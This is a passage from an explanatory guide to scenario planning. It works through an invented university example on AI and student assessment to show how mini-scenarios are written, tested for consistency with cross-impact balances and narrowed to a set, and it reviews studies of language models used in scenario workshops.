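| 3 | Long projects unreliable | Only better-off students | Universities choose |
| 4 | Long projects unreliable | Only better-off students | Most marks from supervised work |
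| 5 | Any coursework | Nearly every student | Universities choose |
| 6 | Any coursework | Nearly every student | Most marks from supervised work |
| 7 | Any coursework | Only better-off students | Universities choose |
| 8 | Any coursework | Only better-off students | Most marks from supervised work |

### Scenarios made for learning

A team may learn a good deal from early scenarios that are no use for making a decision. Shell's four scenarios of 1971 covered a wide range of futures, and each was internally consistent, but top managers could not see what to do with them. The managers were used to risk and regularly bet millions of dollars on wells that might be dry. But they could use geological theory and comparable sites to decide where to drill, while the scenarios gave them only "raw uncertainties".

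Wack called such sets first-generation scenarios. He criticised companies for stopping there, but thought it almost impossible to reach good decision scenarios without them. He wrote that their goal was "not action but understanding". Planners use them to see how the system works, how its forces are connected, and which apparent uncertainties are predetermined.

Shell's planners, for example, compared Iran's oil production with its reserves under each of the four scenarios. The scenarios gave three different paths for production, but in all four, the number of years the reserves would last fell rapidly. The planners concluded that in every case Iran would stop trying to expand production and try to raise prices instead.

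The university can find the same kind of result in its table. The team had treated AI's ability as uncertain, but AI does short assignments well in all eight combinations. So marks for short essays written at home will be a poor measure of what a student can do. The team can plan for that now and use its scenarios for the harder question of long projects.

Paul Schoemaker made a similar distinction in his 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. In his method, planners identify trends and uncertainties and use them to construct scenarios. He called the early versions learning scenarios, which a team studies and researches before it develops scenarios fit for decisions. Andy Hines, who co-wrote *The current state of scenario development*, suggests that a two-stage process makes most sense for large studies of a whole industry. He advises new foresight teams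 to build support inside their organisation before they attempt such a study.

First-generation and learning scenarios have the same purpose as mini-scenarios, but they don't have to be short. Shell's 1971 set included figures for government revenue per barrel up to 1985. Producing such figures would be far too much work for sketches a team expects to discard.

### What to put on the card

Planners have no standard template for a mini-scenario. *The current state of scenario development* observes that most methods concentrate on the story's logic and give little guidance on writing it. A mini-scenario for testing a decision needs a title, the outcome of each driver, three to five linked events, one signpost, and a sentence on what the decision-maker would do, and it should all fit on a card.

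The title makes the scenario easy to refer to, and works best if it is neutral about the future it describes. The list of outcomes lets the team check that two mini-scenarios differ. The events explain how the outcomes could come about, so each should help to cause the next. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that would show which scenario is unfolding, such as a published price or a change in the law. "Growing concern about AI" is too vague to be a signpost, because two people could disagree about whether it had happened. The mini-scenario's last sentence shows whether the scenario matters to the focal question. If the university would do the same thing in two scenarios, it may not need both.

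Here are two of the university's eight, both invented like the rest of the example. The first is combination 7.

> *Paid Help.* AI can do any coursework by 2028, only better-off students can afford it, and universities choose their own methods. Companies bid for scarce computing, so the best systems stay expensive and students who can pay earn higher project marks. Poorer students protest, and the regulator investigates but lets each university choose a remedy. The signpost is that bursary students' project marks fall behind everyone else's. The university keeps projects but examines every student on them in person.

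The second is combination 2, in which all three drivers turn out the other way.

> *Exams Anyway.* AI is unreliable on long projects, nearly every student can afford it, and most marks must come from supervised work. By 2027, students use cheap AI for most short essays. A newspaper finds graduates who wrote none of these essays themselves, so ministers demand a simple national rule. In 2029, the regulator requires most marks to come from supervised work, even in courses built on long projects. The signpost is the regulator opening a consultation on supervised marks. The university builds exam halls and keeps long projects for a minority of marks.

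Neither sketch includes named characters, dialogue, statistics or a probability. Both also leave out the number of 18-year-olds, because it is the same in all eight, and employers' reliance on degrees, which the team can work out later. With so little detail, it is easy to see a gap in the reasoning of *Paid Help*. The regulator investigates a serious problem and then does nothing about it, which the writer needed to reach the chosen outcome but didn't explain. When the team tests the set, it will have to find a reason or drop the scenario. A language model can produce a sketch like this in seconds, but somebody still has to check its reasoning for gaps.

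### The dispute over two axes

If the university had built a grid from just AI's ability and its price, it would probably have written neither *Paid Help* nor *Exams Anyway*. The team would still have had to decide what the regulator did in each of the grid's four quarters. It could easily have assumed strict rules where AI can do any coursework and no strict rules where it can't, which would produce combinations 1, 3, 6 and 8. *Paid Help* has capable AI and no strict rule, while *Exams Anyway* has a strict rule and less capable AI, so the team would have left both out without deciding to reject them.

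If each of *k* drivers has two outcomes, there are 2ᵏ combinations. A grid that settles all the other drivers in this way includes four of them, which is half the combinations for three drivers and an eighth for five.

Roth and colleagues argue that planners who rely on grids systematically leave out scenarios that could be critical. They point out that Wright and Cairns allow a third factor only as a replacement when the first two turn out to overlap, so a third factor that matters as much as the other two has no axis of its own.

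Roth and colleagues also object to how planners define the ends of an axis. One published grid about digital technology has an axis running from hands-off government to a state that actively builds new industries. That axis leaves out central planning. They would replace each end with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the government is hands-off, so that every possible policy has a place. Doing this to both axes of the grid produces four questions and sixteen combinations, four of which were in the original grid.

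Their example proves that a grid can leave out futures, but a single case can't show how often the missing ones would have mattered. Some of the twelve extra futures are also hard to imagine, such as one where a government is both hands-off and actively building industries, unless it treats different industries differently. And a set of scenarios only has to include the futures that would change the decision.

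Defenders of the grid can reply that the axes are only a starting point. UNDP's guide tells planners to describe how the two main drivers interact in each quarter, then add other drivers that may affect that quarter indirectly. The university's team could add the regulator's rule this way. This answers the objection if the team considers more than one outcome for the added driver, but if it picks only the outcome that seems to follow from the axes, the scenarios will still omit the same combinations.

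Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, offer a more qualified defence. They found that planners interpret the grid in very different ways, even within the intuitive-logics school, and they set out its advantages and drawbacks under two interpretations. They think planners can use the grid more rigorously if they know which interpretation they have chosen. For example, the university could treat AI's ability and price as causes that determine the rest of each story, or use them only to keep the four stories apart and let the regulator act independently in each. *Paid Help* and *Exams Anyway* are possible only with the second approach.

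The grid is easy to explain, which helps when many people have to use the scenarios. A team can keep it and still guard against the hidden driver. In each of the four sketches, they reverse the outcome of the most important driver left off the axes and ask whether the decision would change. For the university, reversing the regulator's rule would change the decision in all four, because the rule determines whether most marks can come from work done at home. The rule therefore needs its own axis or extra mini-scenarios outside the grid.

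## How are mini-scenarios tested and reduced to a few?

The university has eight combinations of outcomes and has written cards for two of them, *Paid Help* and *Exams Anyway*. Before anyone writes a full narrative, the team has to find out which of the eight are internally consistent and which would help it understand assessment in 2032. Some tests check a single story for faults, some check whether outcomes conflict, and some apply only to the whole set.

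### Checking one scenario

Schoemaker's 1995 article gives three checks for a draft scenario. Planners ask whether its trends fit the time frame, whether its outcomes can occur together, and whether the main actors would accept their position in it. He gives full employment with zero inflation as an example of outcomes that don't go together, and low oil prices as a situation that oil-exporting countries may not tolerate for long. If powerful actors dislike their position and can change it, the scenario will turn into a different one, and he advises planners to describe that one instead.

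The first check reveals a problem with *Paid Help*. In this scenario, AI can do any coursework by 2028, but scarce computing keeps the best systems expensive until 2032. High prices would encourage companies to build more computing centres, and some would open within four years. The story fits its time frame only if demand grows as fast as supply, so the team adds that condition to the card.

The third check exposes a gap in the sketch, which doesn't explain why the regulator investigates but does not act. Poorer students and their parents would object, and ministers could change the law. To explain this, the team returns to the disability lawyer's question about whether courts will give some students a right to use AI in assessments. If a court did so in 2029, a single national exam rule would be open to legal challenge, so the regulator would have a reason not to act. Universities could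 then calm the protests by examining every student in person, which would make paid help less valuable.

The scenario now makes sense, but it needs a court ruling and strong demand for computing as well as its original three outcomes. Each repair adds another condition, which makes the scenario less likely. One or two repairs are reasonable, but if a scenario needs five, someone is probably keeping it because they like it.

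### Following the causes

A list of outcomes describes only the end of a scenario, so the team also has to work out how the present could lead there. Hughes compared 13 classifications of scenario methods and found that most treat a scenario as a succession of events, although some also allow a "snapshot" of one moment. For a mini-scenario, the team can start from 2026 and write down each change that leads to the end state. For each change, it asks who acts, why they would act then, how long it would take, and who might stop them.

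In *Exams Anyway*, the regulator rules in 2029 that most marks must come from supervised work. If planning and building an examination hall takes four years, a university that waits for the rule will not have a new hall by 2032 and would have to rent space or rearrange its timetable. The end state is still possible, but the university may need to commit money before it knows what the regulator will do. A team that checked only the three outcomes could easily miss this.

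Walking through the causes this way may also lead a team to reject a surprising scenario after one poor attempt to explain it. In a note to his MIT Sloan Management Review article, Schoemaker says that asking people why an extreme outcome might occur can narrow the range they consider, because they don't believe the reasons they come up with. It is fairer to have two people look separately for a causal path to the scenario, and to drop it only if neither finds one.

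### Looking for contradictory pairs

Checking combinations one by one is impractical when a team has hundreds of them. In morphological analysis, planners instead take one outcome from each of two drivers and ask whether both could be true in the same future. If not, they remove every combination that contains that pair.

If driver *i* has *k*(*i*) outcomes, the number of outcome pairs to judge is the sum of *k*(*i*) × *k*(*j*) over all pairs of drivers. Five drivers with two outcomes each form ten pairs of drivers, each with four outcome pairs, so the team makes 40 judgements. The same drivers have only 32 combinations of outcomes. One forbidden outcome pair removes eight of them, because the other three drivers can still vary in 2 × 2 × 2 ways.

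With so few outcomes, judging pairs is more work than reading every combination, but it saves time in larger tables. Ritchey's seven drivers with six outcomes each have 21 × 36 = 756 pairs of outcomes. At a minute each, judging the pairs would take less than 13 hours, while reading every combination would take nearly 4,700.

A second forbidden pair may remove fewer new combinations than the first. Suppose the five-driver team first rules out strong growth with high unemployment, which removes eight combinations. It then rules out strong growth with falling trade. Eight combinations contain this pair, but the first step already removed four of them, so the second removes only four more, for a total of 12.

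Pairwise checks miss contradictions that arise only when three outcomes are combined. For example, a scenario might combine rising student numbers, unchanged total public funding for teaching, and rising funding per student. Any two of these can happen together, but all three cannot, because total funding is the number of students multiplied by the funding for each. A team that checked only pairs would keep this impossible scenario, so it should also read through the remaining combinations, or at least those it might use.

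The university has 12 pairs to judge, and none is a contradiction. Capable AI without a strict rule is odd, but a court ruling could produce that pair. Ministers could also impose a strict rule after a scandal, even if AI were still unreliable. All eight combinations remain, so the team needs either a finer test or another reason for choosing among them.

### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published such a test, cross-impact balances, in 2006. Researchers at RAND had developed cross-impact methods in the 1960s that used the probabilities of separate events to find the most likely combinations. Weimer-Jehle's method uses expert scores instead of probabilities. Experts score how strongly each outcome of one driver favours or hinders each outcome of the others, using positive numbers for favouring, negative numbers for hindering, and zero for no direct influence.

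*Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) illustrates the idea with world population, income and education. High education favours high income, and together they favour low population growth. High income also helps keep education high. The combination is consistent because these outcomes support one another. If education is low while income stays high and population growth stays low, the outcomes no longer support one another, because low education gives no reason to expect either of the other two, and high income is a reason to expect better education.

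To test a combination, the analyst takes one driver at a time and adds up the scores that each of its possible outcomes receives from the other drivers' outcomes in the combination. The combination is consistent if no driver has an outcome with a higher total than the chosen one. If it is inconsistent, the analyst can record how far each chosen outcome's total falls below the highest total for that driver. The largest shortfall is the combination's inconsistency score, which is zero for a consistent combination.

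The university's team uses the same three drivers as before. In its structural analysis, the team recorded that AI's ability weakly influences price, but not whether it raises or lowers it. At the time, the team was thinking that more capable systems cost more to run, which would make cheap AI less likely. It now decides that competition between companies with capable systems matters slightly more, so near-complete ability makes cheap AI more likely. These are the team's scores, invented like the rest of the example.

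| Outcome exerting the influence | Effect on "AI can do any coursework" | Effect on "nearly every student can afford it" | Effect on "most marks from supervised work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do any coursework | – | +1 | +2 |
| Nearly every student can afford strong AI | +1 | – | +1 |
| Most marks must come from supervised work | 0 | 0 | – |

Opposite outcomes have opposite effects. For instance, AI being unreliable on long projects gives −1 to "nearly every student can afford it" and +1 to "only better-off students can afford it". Neither outcome of the regulator's rule affects the other two drivers.

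In *Paid Help*, expensive AI and near-complete ability each give the other −1. Letting universities choose gets −2 from near-complete ability and +1 from expensive AI, for a total of −1. Each rival outcome has a total of +1, so all three outcomes in the scenario fall short by two points and the scenario fails.

The next table shows the support for the chosen outcome of each driver in all eight combinations.

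| Combination | Support for ability outcome | Support for price outcome | Support for rule outcome | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unreliable, affordable, universities choose | −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 2. Unreliable, affordable, supervised (*Exams Anyway*) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3. Unreliable, expensive, universities choose | +1 | +1 | +3 | **0** |
| 4. Unreliable, expensive, supervised | +1 | +1 | −3 | 6 |
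| 5. Any coursework, affordable, universities choose | +1 | +1 | −3 | 6 |
| 6. Any coursework, affordable, supervised | +1 | +1 | +3 | **0** |
| 7. Any coursework, expensive, universities choose (*Paid Help*) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 8. Any coursework, expensive, supervised | −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |

Only combinations 3 and 6 survive. In one, AI is limited and expensive and the regulator leaves universities alone. In the other, AI is capable and cheap and the regulator demands supervised work. A team that accepted this result would in effect have one driver instead of three, because all three now change together. It would also have thrown out combination 1, the university's own ghost scenario.

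### When a weak score decides

Combinations 1 and 8 fail only because of the two scores of +1 between ability and price. Another team might think that competition and running costs cancel out, and that cheap computing makes no difference to ability, and so set both scores to zero. Nothing would then favour one ability or price over another, and combinations 1, 3, 6 and 8 would survive. The university would have got the same four from a grid of ability and price if it had let the regulator's rule follow from AI's ability.

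A third team might keep the +1 from cheap AI to ability but decide that running costs outweigh competition, so that near-complete ability gives −1 to cheap AI. No combination then survives, because capable AI would make AI expensive, expensive AI would limit ability, limited ability would make AI cheap again, and cheap AI would restore ability. This cycle might mean that the drivers would keep changing, or that the team had scored something wrongly.

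So two, four or no scenarios survive, depending on which of three reasonable opinions the team holds about a weak influence. *Paid Help* and *Exams Anyway* fail in all three cases, but a small change to the scores can reverse that result too. If the two scores between ability and price are zero, and the team raises the effect of cheap AI on the rule from one to two, the influences on the rule balance in both scenarios and both survive.

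When planners seriously disagree about scores, they can repeat the calculation with each plausible alternative and place more trust in eliminations that hold under all of them. Combinations 4 and 5, with inconsistency scores of six, are much safer to drop than the four combinations with scores of two. *Large-scale scenarios as boundary conditions* (Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha, 2019) applies a related idea to global scenarios, looking for states of the world that stay stable when local and regional activity disturbs them slightly.

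More fundamentally, a consistency score measures agreement with what the experts already believe about causes. A future may fail the test because it is impossible, or merely because it would surprise them. Lloyd and Schweizer acknowledge that the calculation cannot distinguish an impossible scenario from an unlikely one. They also quote two critics of conventional scenario building, Postma and Liebl, who found it striking how often planners had left out events that later happened, or had excluded them as "inconsistent". In the early twentieth century, US Secretary of War Newton Baker dismissed the idea that aircraft could sink battleships as nonsense, so he would presumably have scored that influence as zero in a matrix.

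Dropping unlikely combinations is especially risky when planners want to know how bad things could get. In *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) object to assessing risk with cross-impact methods that don't use probabilities. Risk assessors usually want an estimate that may be too high but not too low. If an analyst discards a harmful combination for being inconsistent, the estimate treats its probability as zero and could therefore be too low. They propose a version that uses probabilities, which experts can state in several ways.

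The calculation can discard the futures that planners most need to see, but Lloyd and Schweizer argue that group judgement has the same faults and makes them harder to spot. In a workshop, participants have to keep many influences in mind at once, senior people can sway the rest, and outsiders can't reconstruct why a scenario was kept. With cross-impact balances, experts can score the influences independently, and a critic can find the exact score that eliminated a scenario. In the university example, the three rival teams would at least know that they disagreed about ability and price.

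Lloyd and Schweizer cite a review of 136 studies of professional predictions, such as whether prisoners would violate parole. Fixed procedures almost always did as well as human judgement or better. This supports using rules to combine information, but researchers could check those predictions against what happened, which nobody can do for a set of scenarios for 2100. Lloyd and Schweizer also make their claim only for scientific assessments, not for business planning. The review *Socio-technical energy scenarios* examined 13 reports that used the method and grouped researchers' statements into seven kinds of promise and seven kinds of challenge, but researchers' opinions of their own method are weaker evidence than a comparison of results.

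### The test of the IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-known test of published scenarios with this method examined the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000 by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report has four storylines, which come from a grid with globalisation or regionalism on one axis and conventional or sustainable development on the other. Six modelling teams developed the storylines into 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, and the IPCC called all 40 equally valid.

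Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used cross-impact balances to examine that set in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. Vanessa Schweizer had done an earlier version for her doctorate, which she summarises in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. She broke each scenario into separate judgements about how its drivers affect one another, then calculated its consistency. The scenarios varied in consistency. Some described trends that reinforce themselves over the long term, and others unstable or transitional situations.

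She also looked at combinations that the IPCC had not necessarily included. Some futures with very heavy use of carbon, and emissions that might exceed the highest in the report, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the judgements. The scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, which rely mainly on non-fossil energy, were more sensitive to the judgements. They became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy influenced energy systems more strongly.

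Schweizer noted that global emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, as her analysis might have suggested. That agreement is encouraging, but it covers only a few years of scenarios that run for a century. Consistency also doesn't make a carbon-heavy future more likely than a cleaner one. The test shows that "equally valid" was too strong if it meant that every scenario described a lasting trend equally well. It also shows that a set of scenarios that looks varied can leave out a consistent future that matters for policy.

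Because the low-emission scenarios were so sensitive to policy, Schweizer recommended that future studies treat energy and emissions policies as explicit drivers. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) reviewed the 2012 test and concluded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

According to Lloyd and Schweizer, Schweizer and O'Neill then applied the method to that next round. They used 13 drivers with three outcomes each, which makes about 1.6 million combinations. Experts had to score how each outcome would influence every outcome of the other drivers, which took 1,404 judgements. The researchers divided these among specialists, who could each give 108 in about an hour. Among the 1,000 most consistent combinations, the researchers found that the quality of government was important to how hard societies would find it to adapt to climate change.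 Earlier scenarios had treated the quality of government superficially, and most of the experts had never modelled it.

That discovery took a survey, a scoring protocol and many specialists, but a university with three drivers and eight combinations can do the arithmetic on paper. For larger studies, ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains the ScenarioWizard program.

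### Choosing a set

A scenario can pass every test and still add nothing to the set. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, lists as one of the usual criteria that the scenarios in a set should differ in structure and not be variations on one base case. The simplest way to measure this is to count the drivers on which two scenarios differ. Combinations 3 and 6 differ on all three, while 5 and 6 differ only on the regulator's rule.

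Counting drivers treats every difference as equally important, which it may not be for the decision. Combinations 5 and 6 differ on one driver, but in 6 the university has to provide supervised places for most of its assessment and in 5 it doesn't. Combinations 1 and 3 also differ on one driver, the price of AI, yet in both the university could go on setting long projects much as it does now. It therefore makes sense to group combinations by what the university would do:

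- In combinations 1 and 3, it keeps long projects for most marks and trusts students to do them at home.
- In combinations 5 and 7, it keeps long projects but examines every student on them in person.
- In combinations 2, 4, 6 and 8, it needs examination halls or other supervised places for most marks.

A team that kept only the two scenarios that passed the cross-impact test would have nothing from the second group and would never consider whether to train staff for thousands of individual oral examinations, which may take as long to arrange as a new hall. Relevance is a good reason to bring back a scenario that narrowly failed a consistency test, provided its chain of causes is believable.

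The university chooses combination 1, its ghost scenario, from the first group, although combination 3 is more consistent, because university leaders, like the managers at Shell, need to recognise their own outlook in the set. The full narrative will have to explain why AI stays cheap without getting better at long projects, and writing that explanation will test the assumption behind the present plan.

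From the second group, it chooses *Paid Help* over combination 5, which leads to a similar response but has a far worse inconsistency score. *Paid Help* also raises the problem of fairness between richer and poorer students.

The third group contains both *Exams Anyway* and combination 6, the best-supported future with strict rules. The team can use both, because the first can lead to the second. The regulator introduces its rule in 2029 after the newspaper scandal, while AI is still unreliable on long projects. In 2031, AI becomes able to do any coursework, and the scenario ends in combination 6. The rule still arrives before the AI that would seem to justify it. This is the most useful feature of *Exams Anyway*, because a university that waited to start building until AI could complete long projects would be too late.

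The team now checks what its three scenarios cover. Each outcome of each driver appears at the end of at least one scenario, and nine of the 12 possible pairs of outcomes appear. The missing pairs are unreliable AI with high prices, unreliable AI with strict rules, and high prices with strict rules. Adding combination 4 would cover all three, but it has an inconsistency score of six and calls for supervised places, which the set already includes. The team leaves it out and records why.

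Even complete coverage of this kind would be limited to the drivers and outcomes in the table. Lloyd and Schweizer say planners may omit an important future because they failed to imagine it or because they thought it undesirable and didn't want to investigate it. A calculation can help with the second cause of omission by listing the unwelcome combinations, but not with the first. *Scenario processes for socio-environmental systems analysis of futures* (2020), a research review, still lists surprise and scenario diversity among the main problems researchers need to work on.

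### How many to keep

Mercer reduced the mini-scenarios to two or three, but others keep more. The IPCC used four storylines, and a UK government team cut 32 combinations of outcomes for AI to five scenarios. Lloyd and Schweizer explain that planners in the intuitive-logics tradition use scenarios to show that the future is not fixed, and two or four are enough for that. Someone taking a statistical sample of the range of possible futures would want far more. Lloyd and Schweizer mention that the US National Park Service has put grids inside grids to get 16 scenarios, but say this is very rare.

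With only two scenarios, people may see one as good and the other as bad, and with only three, they may take the middle one for a forecast. The university's three scenarios are less likely to be read this way because they do not fall along a single scale. *Paid Help* has capable AI and no strict rule, so it does not lie between the other two.

There is no correct number of scenarios, but a team can use the decision it faces to judge when to stop adding them. It should add a scenario if that would expose a weakness in a plan that the existing ones don't, and remove one if it would make the same choices without it. The university could justify a fourth scenario if price had a large effect on how it should run supervised exams, for example if students took AI systems into the hall. Otherwise, a fourth scenario would take money and attention without changing what the university builds.

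### When to go back to the drivers

Sometimes mini-scenarios fail a test because the team has the wrong list of drivers. If every surviving scenario leads to the same decision, the drivers may be irrelevant to the focal question, or the decision may be easier than the team thought. To find out which, the team can look for a future in which its preferred choice would do badly. If that future depends on something missing from the table, such as a change in how employers recruit, the team should add it and form new combinations.

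If nearly every combination fails, the drivers may be too closely connected, as the university's appeared to be under its first scores. When only one dimension is left, the team should look for another important uncertainty that does not follow from it. If every combination fails, the team should first check the signs of the scores and then ask whether something outside the list could stop the cycle. For the university, a government subsidy could keep capable AI cheap despite its running costs.

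A mini-scenario may also depend on an event that nobody listed. For example, *Paid Help* works only because a court limits what the regulator can do. The team can leave the ruling as an event in that one story, since it affects the decision only through the regulator's rule. But if the court could also require universities to offer some students assessment with AI, the ruling would change what the university has to provide even under strict rules, so it should be a driver.

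Going back takes little work at this stage, but it also lets a team whose preferred scenario has failed adjust the scores until it passes. The university could rescue its ghost scenario, for example, by setting both scores between ability and price to zero. It should write down its scores and reasons before it runs the calculation, and give a new reason for every later change. If two members still disagree about a score, they should keep both versions and examine every scenario that passes under either.

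## How quickly can this be done, and what do language models add?

A Delphi survey or a full structural analysis can take three to six months. Many organisations have to decide sooner, so planners have designed shorter formats that take from a day to about two months. Some planners now also use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to research assumptions and write up scenarios.

### One day or thirty hours

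Mercer's 1997 process takes one day and has four sessions. In the first, participants work out the drivers that will shape the world up to 2025, and in the second, those that will shape their own industry up to 2010. In the third, they develop alternative scenarios. In the fourth, they look for the key turning points and develop strategies robust enough to work in more than one future.

An eight-hour day leaves about two hours for each session. The university's team could score three drivers and read through eight combinations in that time, but it could not also interview outsiders, such as the disability lawyer. A team that wants their views has to interview them beforehand or invite them for the day.

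Duus allows more time. His groups chose a problem, a time horizon and a level of analysis, such as a whole economy or one industry, before they cut their drivers down to two for the grid. After naming their four scenarios, they wrote them up, filled gaps in the data and described the consequences for the organisations affected.

Each participant spent about 30 hours on the scenarios and a report, so a typical group spent about 130 hours on four scenarios. Duus writes that conventional projects can take thousands of hours. He recommends a team of about five people with different backgrounds who work for three full days or spread the hours over several weeks.

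This procedure eliminates drivers, but it has no step for eliminating scenarios. Duus does have a seven-point test, which the groups had to satisfy as they wrote their narratives. Each scenario should differ from the present, follow from it, be realistic and be internally consistent. The set should contain distinct scenarios of roughly equal probability and take every influential driver into account. These checks are sensible, but a group that applies them while writing may find a fault only after doing much of the work. Requiring each scenario to differ from the present would also rule out the university's ghost scenario, in which assessment in 2032 looks much as it does in 2026.

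### Starting from the ghost scenario

Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, save time by narrowing the subject. They begin with what the organisation's leaders already assume and research only the assumptions that matter most. MIT Sloan Management Review, which published the article in December 2025, presents the process as a remedy for scenario work that costs too much and produces insights too slowly. It has six steps:

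1. Identify who will use the scenarios, and for what.
2. List the assumptions in the ghost scenario.
3. Choose three to five of them to challenge.
4. Research how those assumptions could turn out differently.
5. Develop scenarios from the alternatives.
6. Make sure the intended users actually use them.

Planners settle the first three steps with top management and can use language models in the other three. The third step saves the most research, because a team with four assumptions to investigate does not need a list of eighty drivers. But it also lets senior managers influence which of their own beliefs the team will question. If they steer the team away from an uncomfortable belief, the scenarios will not test it.

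### Fazer and Unum

The article describes two companies that used the process. Fazer, a Finnish food company, had started with questions such as what would happen if its margins fell sharply. Its strategy team found these too focused on the company itself and turned to outside conditions, such as the supply of raw materials.

The planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers all agreed the business held, then worked with the management team to pick three or four to focus on. At the end of March 2024, 20 senior staff from departments including procurement, research and finance met for two days and added their views on eight of the 15. A month later, still within two months of starting, the team had about six possible futures. It dropped a few because they were too similar to others or had too little to do with the core assumptions.

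One of the new scenarios was about climate change, which Fazer had mainly thought of as a matter of reducing emissions. In the scenario, countermeasures fail or are not enough, and the crops Fazer depends on suffer. That made managers consider the effects on suppliers, customers and the company's own operations, including where crops might grow in future.

Unum Ltd., a British provider of employee benefits such as income protection insurance, had less time. It began in January 2025 and had to present scenarios and a draft strategy to its board by May. The strategy team took assumptions from company documents and from a recent survey and interviews with executives, and grouped them into 15 topics. Language models suggested sources on each topic, which the team then read for itself.

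At a one-day workshop in February, groups received cards that each stated the opposite of an assumption. One card might say that AI creates highly skilled jobs, and its counterpart that AI puts many people out of work. Each group worked out a sequence of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040, ten years after the strategy ends. The participants then merged sequences that overlapped. The resulting scenarios tested assumptions about whether AI would mainly displace or create jobs and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. In March, the team presented the executives with the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

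Both companies in effect used mini-scenarios. Fazer's workshop descriptions were 200 to 300 words long, and Unum's groups mapped events before anyone wrote a story. Both also cut or merged their early versions, but the article gives overlap and relevance as the reasons and doesn't describe anyone rejecting a future because its causes made no sense.

### How much time the models saved

At both companies, language models turned the workshop material into narratives, and other AI tools turned the narratives into videos. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time needed to produce both by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum.

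Nobody at either company made the same scenarios by hand for comparison. Ramírez and colleagues also say that the companies would not have made videos without AI, so part of the time saved is time they would never have spent. All four authors have a stake in the result. Joakim Köhler works for Fazer's confectionery business and Matt Mennell for Unum, while Rafael Ramírez and Trudi Lang run scenario programmes at Oxford, where the method was developed.

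Even if the estimates are right, they cover only the writing. If writing takes a fifth of a project's hours, halving that time saves a tenth of the total. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, from the Queensland University of Technology, reports a larger figure in its headline, a 60 per cent cut in the cost of foresight, but a cost saving can't be compared directly with a saving in drafting time.

Some of the slow work is also worth keeping. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) recall in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell's managers ignored some early scenarios written by a small group of planners in London, including one that anticipated the tripling of oil prices. The planners had not involved enough top leaders. Later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had more effect, because senior leaders felt they owned them. A strategy team that can produce a full set of scenarios in an afternoon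 without its executives could easily repeat the mistake. Fazer and Unum avoided it by keeping the workshops.

### Language models in workshops

Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared four-hour workshops with and without a language model. The participants were 32 managers from three Taiwanese firms. One group of ten used whiteboards and sticky notes. The other two groups, with 22 managers in total, used an assistant built on Google's Gemini to help organise their brainstorming and write narratives.

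The groups with AI listed an average of 25.5 drivers and 12.5 strategic options, compared with 14 and seven in the group without it. They also rated the workshop as a more efficient use of time. All the workshops lasted four hours, so this rating measures the managers' impressions rather than time saved.

The evidence for the extra drivers is weaker than Wu's reported p-value of 0.055 suggests. That value would mean that chance alone produces such a large gap about one time in 18. But the comparison has only three observations, one per workshop, and the standard calculation from Wu's averages and spread gives about 0.23, or nearly one time in four. Wu also does not describe assigning the groups at random, so differences between the firms may explain the gap. The groups with and without AI both finished with three narratives, which Wu attributes to the four-hour limit.

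Researchers at UNSW Business School in Sydney worked with more groups but had no comparison group. They developed their approach while teaching an executive MBA course seven times and running more than a dozen consulting sessions. The school's account, *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, describes three ways to prompt a model. A user can ask for scenarios directly, have the model identify trends and then uncertainties before writing scenarios, or add a round in which the model criticises and revises its own work. People then check whether the scenarios cover a wide enough range and make sense for the organisation, and adjust their time horizon, complexity or tone.

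George Shinkle, who led the research, says that work which used to need two days away from the office can now start with a 20-minute conversation that produces a dozen plausible futures. The claim about speed is believable, but the courses were not designed to test whether those futures are as good as what a group would produce in two days.

### A simulated panel of experts

Language models can also score how drivers affect one another. In Ross and Ross (2026), *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer reviewed, one model played five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The simulated experts chose 15 drivers with three outcomes each and scored every influence for cross-impact balances. That takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, or more than 17 hours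 at the 108 an hour that Schweizer and O'Neill's specialists managed.

Ross and Ross also had the panel rate its confidence in each score from one to five. Their program then repeated the calculation many times with scores drawn at random around the originals, varying the least confident scores most. At the lowest confidence, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so if the draws follow a normal distribution, a score of +1 turns negative about a quarter of the time. At the highest confidence, it is 0.2 points, and the sign almost never changes. This is a good way to address the university's problem, where one weak score between AI's ability and its price decided which scenarios survived. A team could use the same procedure on scores from human experts.

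The simulated panel is harder to trust. Ross and Ross told the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that others could check the reasoning. But all five experts came from one model, so they may share its mistakes. Because the model was told to produce disagreement, that disagreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is uncertain than disagreement among five independent specialists would be. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help to the extent that those models make different mistakes. They also warn that a combination can pass the consistency test and still not make a coherent story.

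### Polyscene

Polyscene, a program Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses no language model. An analyst writes down which events can happen, what each requires and changes, and what the actors want. The program then searches for chains of events up to a set length and returns one chain for each final outcome it can reach.

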